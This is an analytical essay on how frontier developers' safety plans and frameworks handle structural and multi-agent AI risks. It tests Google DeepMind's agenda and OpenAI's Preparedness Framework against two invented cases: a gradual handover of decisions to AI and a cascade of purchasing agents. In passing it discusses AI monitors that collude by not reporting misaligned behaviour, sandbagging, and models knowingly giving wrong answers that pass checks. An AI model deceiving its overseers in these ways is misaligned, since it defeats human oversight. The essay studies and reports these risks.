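# How Frontier AI Developers' Safety Plans Treat Multi-Agent and Structural Risks

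## What developers publish on safety and which risks are in question

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Since 2023 they have published documents on how they plan to keep their models from causing serious harm. Most of these documents focus on a few dangers, such as a person using a model to build a weapon, or a model working against the people who run it. Researchers inside and outside the companies have also described harms that arise from competition between firms or states, or from interactions among many AI systems, rather than from a single misused or misbehaving model. Whether a document should cover those harms depends partly on what kind of document it is.

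### Three kinds of document

A technical safety agenda sets out the research a developer plans to do and the risks that the research should reduce. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a long agenda from Google DeepMind, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It states its working assumptions, for instance that developers may plausibly build very powerful AI by 2030, and then describes the techniques Google DeepMind intends to use. These include having AI systems help people supervise other AI systems, and monitoring a deployed model as a company might monitor an employee it does not trust. Shah, Irpan and colleagues call the approach exploratory and expect it to change. An agenda of this kind commits a developer to very little,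 and Google DeepMind could drop one of these lines of research without breaking a promise.

A frontier safety framework is a set of mostly if-then rules that a company writes for itself. The company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help towards a biological weapon, sets a threshold for it, and tests its models against that threshold. If a model reaches it, the company has to add safeguards, which may mean tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), limits on what users can get out of it, or a halt to its release or development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write one, and four more joined them later. According to METR's *Common Elements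 of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had done so by December 2025. Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, and eight give conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards during development. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released.

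How far a safety framework binds its developer depends on who can enforce it. Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as voluntary and has revised it eight times since 2023. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, on the ground that the overall risk depends on several developers and one cannot carry the burden alone. Even the goals in the company's own safety roadmap are "not hard commitments". GovAI's outside analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, reports a further argument for loosening the rules, which is that a crossed threshold could trigger very costly measures or even a pause under the old policy, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed one. Anthropic also polices its own compliance. The policy's version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October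 2024 review in which the company admitted several lapses, among them a round of evaluations that finished three days late. Anthropic found these lapses itself and judged them minor.

Legislators have begun to make safety frameworks mandatory. California enacted a law on 29 September 2025 that requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, according to the AGORA legislation database's entry *California SB 53* (2025). An analysis of the bill for the California Legislature says that a developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The law sets the topics a framework must cover, but the developer still writes most of the rules it must follow. OpenAI now maintains a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European requirements. When it published that document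 in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) described its *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that most risk management initiatives remained voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions were turning some practices into legal requirements.

General statements of principle are the least binding documents that developers publish on safety. They are essays, charters and web pages in which a company explains what it believes about the future of AI and what it thinks it owes the public. One example is OpenAI's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, which the company repeats at the start of both its frameworks. Almost any harm would count against that mission, but it would be very hard to show that OpenAI had breached it on a particular day. Statements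 of principle are still useful evidence, because a company can use them to admit to a worry for which it has no test.

### Risks with a culprit and risks without one

Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with an AI system, such as a hacker using a model to help attack a power grid. Nearly all the frameworks address it in some form. Fewer cover misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. Shah and colleagues give the example of a model whose confident answers pass human checks although the model knows they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly enough to include a bias that training has made instinctive, so their definition does not require anything like a plot. They classify harm that the system does not foresee separately, as a mistake. For example, an agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know that the line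 needs maintenance.

With misuse and misalignment there is somebody or something to stop. Block the hacker, or retrain the model, and the harm does not happen.

In 2019, writers on AI risk usually sorted harms into misuse and accidents, where an accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) argued that both categories draw attention to the last step in a chain of causes and away from the earlier ones, and proposed adding a "structural" perspective. Its main example is the outbreak of war in 1914. On one well-known account, Europe's railways helped turn a crisis into a general war because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, even though the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still argue over how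 much the railways mattered.

Their test is to imagine that one person or organisation had behaved differently. If the danger would then have been much smaller, it makes sense to focus on that person or organisation, for example by removing a criminal's access or making an engineer more careful. If the danger would have been about the same, the cause is structural, meaning it lies in the incentives and surroundings in which everyone acts. They suggest that after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope had become so steep than what set it off.

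Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that AI and structure influence each other. AI can change people's situation. If better data analysis let one nuclear power track another's missile submarines, both would have reason to strike early in a crisis, and a war could follow in which no AI system took part. Existing pressures can also shape how people build and use AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after engineers had switched off its emergency braking. Commentators blamed the vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. The engineers had feared that an over-sensitive car would look bad beside competitors' vehicles while the new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Better engineering might have helped, but the engineers were also responding to pressure from their employer and the market.

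One could also call the Uber crash an accident. In a later forum post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Jess Whittlestone and a co-author accept the overlap and treat structure as a perspective one can take on any risk. On that view, it makes sense to ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk, but not what share of AI risk is structural.

A developer deciding what belongs in a research plan needs a definition with clearer limits. Rohin Shah, later the lead author of Google DeepMind's agenda, came closer to one in a comment under another forum post, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. To him, "structural" suggested that the problem lay in the structure and that no specific person or organisation was in the wrong. Dafoe is also among the agenda's authors, and its definition of structural risk is close to his 2019 test. In this narrower sense,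 structural risk is harm that arises from incentives, institutions or the interaction of several parties, and that fixing one person or system would not prevent.

### When AI systems meet each other

Multi-agent risk is harm that arises from the interaction of several AI systems. An agent here is an AI system that pursues a goal with some autonomy, and its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The usual division into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) comes from *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

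Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to reach it together. Hammond and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on American driving rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle. They trained another on Indian rules, under which drivers pull to the left. When the two shared a road, they failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. The experiment shows that agents can fail together even when each follows its own rule correctly. It doesn't measure how often such clashes would occur in practice, because the researchers more or less built in the failure by choosing opposed conventions.

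Conflict here means that agents whose goals partly differ end up with an outcome that could have been better for some of them without being worse for the others. Economists would say that this outcome is not on the Pareto frontier. Wars and lawsuits fit the definition, and so does a fishery that competing fleets have emptied.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. In 2017, many German petrol stations began using software that adjusts prices to rivals' behaviour, the weather and other data. A study by Assad and colleagues, cited by Hammond and colleagues, found that margins rose by 28 per cent in markets with two competing stations and by 9 per cent across markets with any competition. The evidence that the programs had learned to collude comes from the pattern of margins, and the programs were far simpler than current AI models. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination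 to ease as models become better at communicating. They are less hopeful about conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may worsen because these problems come from the agents' goals.

Structural risk and multi-agent risk overlap, but neither contains the other. The railways of 1914 and Uber's disabled brake are examples of structural risk without interacting AI agents. If a warehouse company runs fifty robots on one program and they jam an aisle, the problem is multi-agent but not structural, because the company can correct the program by itself. The two risks overlap when agents have different owners and every owner has a reason to carry on. If rival companies' AI systems steered the fishing fleets, any company that held back alone would lose its catch and probably not save the fish. The petrol stations are a borderline case. Where only two compete, one owner might end the high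 prices by undercutting the other again, but that owner is also earning the higher margin.

### Counting developers, owners and copies

Polarity is the number of actors that hold decisive power. A unipolar world has one such actor and a multipolar world has several. An actor might be a state, a company or conceivably an AI system. It is easy to confuse polarity with things that are simpler to count, especially developers, AI systems under different owners, and running copies of one model.

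Suppose one developer sells 200 shipping companies access to the same model, and each company runs 50 copies. That makes one developer, 200 separately owned systems and 10,000 running copies. The copies have identical parameters, but they may bargain hard against each other because they work for companies that want different things. If one company bought the other 199, this bargaining would stop, but the 10,000 copies could still miscoordinate. If instead four developers supplied the 200 companies, the number of owners and copies would stay the same, but a flaw in one model would no longer affect every company.

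Twelve companies can publish safety frameworks while a single government, or one of the twelve, holds the decisive power, so none of these figures measures polarity. There can also be many agents even with few developers, because software is easy to duplicate, as Hammond and colleagues point out, and a developer can spread the cost of training over millions of instances. Even a world with one developer would very probably contain many interacting AI systems.

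### How a document leaves a risk out

The most open way to leave out a risk is to state that it is out of scope, as Shah and colleagues do with structural risks. Readers can then examine the reason and dispute it.

A framework excludes a risk by criteria when the risk fails one of its tests for inclusion, whether or not the company mentions the risk. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers a capability only if its danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The 2025 version dropped persuasion, which the earlier one had covered. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's explanation that such risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion" and finds it unconvincing. OpenAI's 2026 legal framework does cover harmful manipulation,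 including influence operations and election interference, so a company may exclude a risk from one document and cover much of it in another.

A company can also describe a danger broadly but test for it in one system at a time. In the same legal framework, OpenAI describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down "a model", and its tests before release measure what a single model can do. Those tests could miss harm that appears only when two companies' agents interact. OpenAI also monitors its models after release, which might catch some of these harms, but only from its own side of the exchange.

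Omissions are the hardest to interpret. METR lists two threat models for Meta's framework, cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. The list does not show whether Meta considered risks from interacting AI systems and thought them unlikely, left them to another team, or never discussed them. A company may also address an omitted risk elsewhere. Anthropic, for example, describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as one part of its approach to safety, and leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

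### Two invented cases

Two invented cases make it easier to see what a particular document covers.

In Case A, the firms and government offices of a prosperous country gradually hand over their decisions to AI systems over fifteen years, without anyone breaking a law. A bank first lets its system decide small loans and later lets it set lending policy. The finance ministry first asks for a draft of the budget and eventually passes the draft with few changes. The systems come from several developers and work for hundreds of owners. They do what their owners ask, report honestly and would stop if told to. Each handover saves money or improves the service, and firms that keep people in charge lose customers to firms that do not. The staff who understood the old work retire. By the end, ministers and directors still sign the decisions, but few could say how they would reach different ones, and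 switching the systems off would bring the country to a standstill.

In Case B, which takes place over one afternoon, some forty manufacturers use AI agents to buy materials. The agents run on models from three developers. Each agent has a spending limit and an instruction to keep its factory supplied, and each has performed well for months. A solvent plant closes for a day to repair a valve. One agent orders three weeks of extra stock as a precaution, and the price rises. Other agents treat the rise as a sign of shortage, place large orders, and cancel contracts with suppliers who cannot confirm delivery within the hour. Two of those suppliers can no longer cover their loans and stop shipping, including to a firm that makes dialysis equipment. That firm's purchasing agent cannot find stock within its spending limit. By evening, eleven factories have shut and hospitals in two regions are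 rationing treatment. Engineers who read the logs that night find that no person or agent gave an instruction to cause a shortage and that no agent exceeded its limit.

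## Google DeepMind's stated exclusion of structural risks

Google DeepMind's 2025 agenda defines structural risk, states that it excludes this risk, and gives reasons, which makes it useful for testing the two invented cases. However, its two definitions do not always agree, and some of the reasons fit a slow harm like Case A much better than a fast one like Case B.

### Four areas, grouped by remedy

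Shah and colleagues limit the agenda to severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to significantly harm humanity. A fatal self-driving car crash falls below that threshold, because ordinary cars regularly kill people, and the permanent destruction of humanity is well above it. They do not specify where between these the threshold lies, and hold that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide.

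The agenda then groups the ways AI could cause such harm into four areas, according to the remedy each needs. For example, misuse includes both a terrorist using a model to design a weapon and a person deliberately setting a dangerous AI system loose. The damage would be very different, but a developer would try to stop both in much the same way, by controlling who can use the model and for what. The table follows the agenda's overview, slightly reworded.

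| Area | What happens | What drives the risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user has the AI system cause harm against the developer's intent | The user is an adversary | In scope |
| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent | The AI is an adversary | In scope |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm without realising it | The real world is complex | Out of scope, with four suggested remedies |
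| Structural risks | Several people, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully and no single one is at fault | Incentives, culture and similar pressures | Out of scope |

Shah and colleagues describe the four areas as "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy its own weights out of the company, which would be both misalignment and misuse. In episode 45 of his podcast AXRP, Filan (2025) asked Samuel Albanie, a co-author of the agenda, about some of the overlaps. Albanie replied that the areas were mainly useful for organising mitigation strategies.

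Shah and colleagues trace misalignment to flaws in how developers specify what they want and in what the model learns from that specification. They conclude that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given set of inputs. The other three areas also require looking at the setting in which people use the model. Misuse is one of those three, yet it is in scope, so that requirement cannot be what decides which areas are excluded.

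The company's public announcement was less explicit about what the agenda excludes. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) wrote that the agenda explored four main risk areas "with a deeper focus on misuse and misalignment", and called the approach systematic and comprehensive. They mentioned structural risks once and did not say that the agenda sets two of the four areas aside.

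### Two definitions that can disagree

The agenda's extended abstract defines structural risks as harms from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented just by changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or the safety controls around that system.

The main text defines a structural risk differently, as a harm that no human or AI intends and whose cause stretches over so long a period that people in principle have "plenty of time to counteract it". The lack of intent separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the long period separates them from mistakes.

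The counterfactual definition depends on how many parties would have to change to prevent the harm, while the main-text definition depends on intent and speed. If trading programs at several firms crashed a market within a minute, the harm could be structural under the first definition but not the second. The same applies if two hostile states spent ten years building AI weapons to use on each other, because neither could safely stop alone but they would have intended the harm.

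Some of the agenda's examples of structural risk fit neither definition neatly. One is that AI companions could distract people from more genuine relationships. Any one person could avoid that harm by changing their habits, although it would be harder to change the habits of a whole society. Another is that AI surveillance could help dictatorships entrench themselves, which a dictator presumably intends. A third is that AI systems may be conscious, which would raise the question of how people should treat them even if the systems never interacted. Shah and colleagues add that their examples may or may not count as severe harm. The list seems to be partly a collection of serious worries that did not belong under the other three headings, which may help explain why the team found the area so hard to plan for.

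### Case A is structural on either definition

If one bank's director had insisted on keeping people in charge of lending during the fifteen-year handover in Case A, the bank would have lost customers to its competitors and the handover would have continued. Changing one system's alignment or controls would not have helped either, because every system already behaved as its owner wished. Nobody intended the result, and people had fifteen years to notice the trend. The case is not a mistake in the agenda's sense, since a mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs. Shah and colleagues list a very similar possibility, that AI systems take over more and more political and economic responsibilities until humanity gradually loses control.

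The fifteen years are less reassuring than the definition implies. In the second year, the bank could return to human lending decisions by reassigning a few people. By the twelfth, the people who knew how to set lending policy have retired, and competitors have cut their prices to match the cheaper method. It is therefore easiest for the country to act when there is little to complain about. Under the definition, a harm counts as structural if it leaves time for a response, even if nobody has a reason to respond.

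### Case B falls between the areas

In Case B, forty manufacturers' purchasing agents turn a one-day plant closure into a shortage of dialysis equipment within an afternoon. Nobody intended the shortage, so it isn't misuse. It is harder to determine whether it belongs in any of the other three risk areas.

Under the counterfactual definition, whether this case is structural depends on what one imagines changing. If the first agent had not ordered three weeks of extra stock, the price might not have risen that afternoon and the hospitals would probably have had their supplies. One tighter control on one system would have prevented the harm, so on a literal reading the case is not structural. But any of the forty agents could have placed that order, at that plant closure or the next one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, whom the agenda cites, looked at the danger rather than the particular harm, and here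 the danger would have been about the same without the first agent's order. Their reading is better because almost every chain of events contains some link whose removal would have broken it, so the literal reading would leave hardly any structural risks.

The definition in the main text gives a different result. If the cause is what happened between the plant closing and the factories shutting, the case fails the condition about time, because the cascade began and ended within hours and engineers understood it only when they read the logs that night. The real cause is arguably the spread of similar agents through the industry, which took months, and someone could have used that time to install safeguards. But each agent had performed well throughout, so there was nothing visible to counteract.

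The harm in Case B is fast and unintended, but it does not fit Shah and colleagues' definition of a mistake. They define a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that directly causes harm, short enough that the wider social and technical setting stays roughly constant while the system produces it. Each order in Case B takes only a moment to place, so it meets the condition about constancy, but no single order directly causes the harm, which happens only through the replies of other agents. The orders together do cause the harm, but they come from dozens of systems and change prices, stocks and credit from hour to hour.

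Misalignment is the remaining possibility. Under the agenda's test, a system "knows" about a harm if the reason for its harmful output lies in the model and its training rather than in its surroundings. In one of the agenda's examples, a system jokes about death to a user without knowing that the user is at a funeral. The joke counts as a mistake because the reason for it lies in the surroundings. A purchasing agent that cannot see thirty-nine other agents preparing to do the same thing is in a similar position. A more capable agent, though, might foresee the rush and join it anyway to keep its own factory supplied. Its developer might not endorse that choice, in which case the same behavior would begin to look like misalignment.

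Case B is structural on a sensible reading of one definition, but it falls outside all four areas as the main text defines them. This is consistent with the agenda, which states that the areas are not exhaustive. Case B as described here would probably not reach the agenda's bar for severe harm. For lesser harms, the agenda recommends deploying technology in stages, watching for problems and fixing them as they appear, and a shortage in two regions might be the kind of warning this approach relies on. The gap would matter more for a similar cascade in food or electricity across a continent, where the first occurrence might already be severe.

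Albanie came close to describing this gap in his interview with Filan. When Filan asked about dangerous requests that one AI system makes to another, Albanie said the agenda deferred the subject, although people were thinking about it a lot and he expected much more work on it. He then raised the case of harm building up piecemeal across many actors, perhaps different developers, and said, "We're not explicitly handling that in this approach."

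### The reasons for leaving structural risks out

Shah and colleagues describe structural risks as a much bigger category than the others, in which each risk often needs its own approach. Cyberattacks and biological weapons have little in common, but a developer can work against both by denying bad actors access to the dangerous capability. No comparable measure covers the structural examples. Case A might need laws on which decisions a person must make, Case B might need limits on how quickly purchasing software can cancel contracts, and over-reliance on AI companions might need something different. This variety is a good reason not to promise a solution to the whole category, but it doesn't explain why the agenda addresses none of the risks in it.

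Google DeepMind's next reason is that a developer is badly placed to act on structural risks, because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions. In Case A, if Google refused to sell lending software, the banks would buy it elsewhere. But misuse presents some of the same difficulty. In the passage on the agenda's limitations, Google DeepMind concedes that if one developer protects its models and the others do not, an adversary can switch to a less secure system. It also counts "societal readiness" among the remedies for misuse, which means using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by quickly patching weaknesses in critical infrastructure. That work also depends on outsiders, but the agenda includes it because there is something definite for engineers to do.

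A further, political reason is that deciding what counts as a solution may need a broader discussion among many parties, and a single technical fix is unlikely. This is persuasive for Case A, where some citizens would regard the automated ministries as a loss of self-government, others would welcome the better service, and an AI company has no standing to settle the argument. It is much less persuasive for Case B, where practically everyone would agree that hospitals should not ration dialysis because a plant closed to repair a valve, though people would still argue over who should pay for the safeguards.

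Shah and colleagues' definition assumes that there is time to respond, and they do not argue for this separately. The idea is in tension with one of their working assumptions, that AI systems may come to automate research and drastically speed up progress. If so, a change that would have taken fifteen years might take five. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in December 2025, Shah raised a related concern. He expected AI to speed up safety research about as much as other AI research, because the two kinds of work are so alike. But governance draws on different skills, and he doubted that people who work on it would want to hand it to AI systems. He named speeding up governance as one of the two things he would work on if he had to change careers. He has this concern even though he expects any runaway acceleration to take years, not months.

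Finally, Shah and colleagues argue that work on the included risks will also help with the excluded ones. If developers learn to align models to any target they choose, governments can regulate models using what they call "fuzzy specifications", meaning standards too loose to write as code. A regulator might require, for example, that a purchasing agent take reasonable care not to endanger medical supplies. Such a rule would be hard to build into a model without good alignment techniques, but even with them, somebody still has to write the rule. In Case A the systems already do as their owners ask, so better alignment would change nothing until a government or a group of owners asked for something different.

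### The case for dividing the work this way

A defender of the boundary can add to these reasons. Shah and colleagues leave society to decide how much harm is too much, and the same principle suggests that a company should not design the institutions that would govern it and its rivals. Shah also told Wiblin that companies can do only a few things for safety at a time, because changing one property of a model such as Gemini, Google's main model family, affects others in unexpected ways. A team that also took on inequality and the future of democracy would probably do less about deceptive models, and few people outside the companies can work on those models directly. Institutions also need AI systems that follow instructions before they can set rules for them, so it makes sense for developers to work on getting systems to follow instructions.

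The agenda's rule for deferring risks gives this defence some further support. Preparing early for a severe harm means acting on thin evidence, and Shah and colleagues warn that research on distant problems may produce remedies that prove unworkable or unnecessary. They are also wary of early regulation, and mention that airline deregulation in the United States brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For each risk, they say, a developer can either propose research and safeguards now or wait for more evidence about the capabilities behind it. They argue that waiting is reasonable because capabilities rarely jump without a matching jump in computing power and research effort, so a deferred risk should become visible before it arrives. Their condition is that safety research must speed up in step with AI.

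The rule works well for some of the risks that Google DeepMind defers. One is goal drift, in which a model's aims shift as it reasons and learns while in use. Google DeepMind links goal drift to the ability to learn new things quickly at run time, and wants developers to keep measuring that ability so that they notice when goal drift becomes more plausible. It names no ability to measure for structural risks. It says it leaves out gradual disempowerment because that risk will need its own approach, and more evidence about capabilities would not change that. Case A could happen with systems much less capable than the AGI that the agenda is about, provided they were cheaper than staff and good enough. A developer that followed the rule could therefore defer structural risks indefinitely, since the agenda specifies no finding that would end the deferral.

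The division of work depends on someone outside the company doing the other part. Shah and colleagues acknowledge this, calling the technical work only half of the picture and governance "equally if not more important".

### Mistakes are out for nearly the opposite reason

Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they think that people already know how to deal with them. With no adversary to outwit, ordinary safety engineering such as testing can reduce the risk drastically, as it has for human error. They suggest four remedies:

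- make AI systems more capable;
- keep them out of situations where a few wrong actions could be disastrous;
- pass their actions through a "shield", a separate check that each action is safe;
- deploy them in stages, with the stakes rising gradually.

Google DeepMind judges severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than from misuse or misalignment. It never makes that claim about structural risks, which it calls serious.

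Later evidence from the same company fits the view that mistakes are common and mostly minor. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026) describe an internal prototype that reviewed a million tasks by AI coding agents and flagged suspicious behaviour for people to check. Most flagged events did not come from adversarial intent. Often an agent had misunderstood its instructions or been too eager to finish the job. They wanted to catch problems such as unintentional data deletion as they happened.

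Case B shows a weakness in treating mistakes and structural risks so differently. A shield on each purchasing agent would have approved every order, because every order was within its limit. Testing each agent alone would have shown good results, as months of use did. The reassurance about safety engineering applies to a single system in a stable environment, and the reassurance about time applies to slow change, so neither covers a cascade that takes an afternoon.

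The agenda's discussion of mistakes suggests that they are connected to structural risks. According to the agenda, severe harm from mistakes is most plausible in two settings. One is AI research that produces a dangerous technology without recognising the danger. The other is military use, where competitive pressure could lead a state to deploy a system despite the risk. In the military example, the AI system makes the final error, but it is in a position to do so because of a structural problem, the competitive pressure on the state.

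### Neighbouring risks that fall outside the boundary

Passive loss of control, which others call gradual disempowerment, is the clearest of the related exclusions. The first *International AI Safety Report* distinguished three ways in which people could lose control of AI: somebody could bring it about on purpose, an AI system could take control against its developers' wishes, or people could slip into it passively. Shah and colleagues assign these to misuse, misalignment and structural risks respectively, because they sort risks by remedy. Their agenda therefore covers the first two forms and explicitly excludes the third.

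A footnote to the definition of misalignment sets aside much of "multi-multi alignment", a term the agenda takes from Critch and Krueger for the problem of getting many AI systems to serve many people who want different things. Shah and colleagues say that most harms from such failures would be primarily structural risks in their terminology. If two agents each faithfully serve their owners and together ruin both owners, neither agent is misaligned in the agenda's sense, because neither acts against its developer's intent.

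Shah and colleagues do address one danger from interacting AI systems, which can arise within a single company. Google DeepMind plans to use AI systems to monitor other AI systems, and the monitors might also be misaligned and deliberately not report what they detect. They call this collusion and want any safety case that relies on monitoring to hold up against it. In this case, one developer owns both the monitor and the system it watches, and can change either. The agenda also assumes that dangerous capabilities will appear in centrally developed models, so safeguards can be put in one place.

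"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" also excludes governance, including the race between developers. Its introduction says that if an incautious developer races ahead, restraint by the others may not accomplish very much. The paper does not pursue this because it covers Google DeepMind's own approach, though it expresses hope that the agenda will help build agreement on standards. Dragan and colleagues returned to the subject in the announcement and called a coordinated international approach to governance critical. The race is a clear example of a structural risk by the counterfactual definition, since no single company can end it by changing its own conduct. It also affects the two areas the agenda covers, because competitive pressure gives developers a reason to cut short the tests and safeguards the agenda describes.

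### No revision by July 2026

Google DeepMind has not announced a change in the agenda's scope. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the 2025 agenda "remains the best place to read our overarching vision". They wrote for the company's AGI Safety and Alignment Team, its main group working on technical approaches to existential risk from AI. The work they describe includes monitoring models' written reasoning, aligning current Gemini models, interpreting models' internals and testing for sabotage. They list no area of work on structural risks or on interactions between AI systems with different owners. The company's separate Frontier Safety Framework has added sections on misalignment and harmful manipulation, but neither covers harm for which no one is at fault.

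Other work at the company has moved closer to addressing structural risks. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) argued for safeguards that go beyond aligning individual agents. Sébastien Krier, one of its co-authors, also co-wrote the agenda. In June 2026, Shah and Flynn announced *Three Layers of Agent Security*, a companion paper for policymakers on protecting individual agents, multi-agent systems and the wider ecosystem. They present it as a security paper, but security mostly deals with attackers, and Case B does not involve any.

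## How frontier safety frameworks exclude risks through their entry criteria

Google DeepMind names the risks that its agenda leaves out, but developers seldom do this in frontier safety frameworks. Instead, they set criteria that a risk must meet before their staff have to measure it or guard against it, and they exclude risks that don't meet them, often without mentioning those risks. OpenAI published its criteria in April 2025, in version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, and they are explicit enough to apply to the two invented cases.

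### From threat model to safeguard

The work begins with a threat model, a description of how a particular harm could come about. In the biological part of its framework, OpenAI describes a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) who wants to make a known biological or chemical weapon but needs help to do it.

The company then sets a capability threshold, the point at which a model would make that outcome meaningfully more likely. A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it could give a novice meaningful help beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could run the whole engineering process through laboratory equipment without human intervention.

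OpenAI tests what a model knows about five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to the weapon's release, and how well it can use tools, such as to order precursor materials online. To estimate the most that a determined adversary could get out of the model, the evaluators use a version that almost never refuses and give it the best supporting software available. They run automated tests before each covered model release and can add slower work, such as laboratory studies or testing by outside experts.

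OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of safety leaders, reviews the results and recommends whether to treat the threshold as crossed. Leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The last step is the safeguards, which must be adequate before OpenAI releases a model at High. OpenAI might argue that they are adequate because the model refuses dangerous requests even when users try to trick it, because monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or because only trustworthy customers will have access. METR found many of the same parts in other companies' frameworks, including promises to test models without underestimating their capabilities and timetables for testing during training, before release and afterwards.

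This procedure suits the weapon example because the danger comes from the model's own capabilities. A model that can fix a failed laboratory procedure can do so for anyone with access, so the evaluator doesn't need to know anything about the customer. The company can therefore test the model on its own computers before release and act on the results without anyone else's agreement.

Pre-release tests can miss failures even in a single model. OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) that a model trained for long tasks had failed during limited internal use in ways its existing pre-release evaluations had not captured. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures and began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions. It could do this because one model had produced the failures and the company could examine it. In Case B,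 where forty manufacturers' purchasing agents cause a shortage in an afternoon, testing each agent alone would reveal very little even after the event, because each one behaved as it had for months.

### Five criteria for tracking a risk

Google DeepMind did not specify how bad a harm must be to count as severe. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It says it set this threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

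A capability becomes a Tracked Category, with thresholds and required safeguards, only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

- **Plausible:** someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to a severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- **Severe:** a plausible threat model leads to harm above the bar.
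- **Net new:** nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those people, using existing tools (those of 2021, for example) and no frontier AI.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** once the outcome occurs, people feel the harm at once, or it is bound to follow because no feasible remedy exists.

OpenAI credits Meta's framework with informing the list in part.

A capability that fails one of OpenAI's criteria can still go on a second list, the Research Categories, if it could cause or contribute to severe harm. In 2025 these included long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), and the ability to replicate and survive without human help. OpenAI promises to develop threat models and tests for these capabilities, but attaches fewer requirements to them than to capabilities that meet all the criteria.

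### Cases A and B against the criteria

In Case A, a country's banks and ministries hand their decisions to well-behaved AI systems over fifteen years, until nobody could easily take those decisions back. The table lists verdicts for both cases, several of which are debatable.

| Criterion | Case A: the fifteen-year handover | Case B: the afternoon shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Passes | Passes |
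| Measurable | Fails | Fails with tests of one model |
| Severe | Passes only if the systems later break down | Fails at the scale described |
| Net new | Probably passes | Doubtful |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Depends on the year one has in mind | Passes |

Plausibility is not difficult for either case, since each has a chain of causes that an analyst could write down in advance.

Measurability is much harder to satisfy. In Case A, an evaluation could show that a model sets lending policy as well as a bank's staff do. The result would be the same whether directors in a country overrule the model every week or nobody there has overruled it for ten years. The potential for harm depends on how many offices have stopped exercising judgement. Auditors could measure that with surveys and inspections, but OpenAI's criterion calls for tests of capabilities, and an AI developer has no authority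 to inspect a finance ministry.

The obstacle in Case B is more practical. Evaluators could put forty purchasing agents into a simulated market, close the solvent plant and observe prices. The agents run on models from three developers, but one developer could probably buy access to the other two's models. The result would be a rough guide at best, because it would depend heavily on assumptions about spending limits, cancellation terms and how many firms use agents. Still, the criterion covers tests that OpenAI could construct, and in principle it could construct this one.

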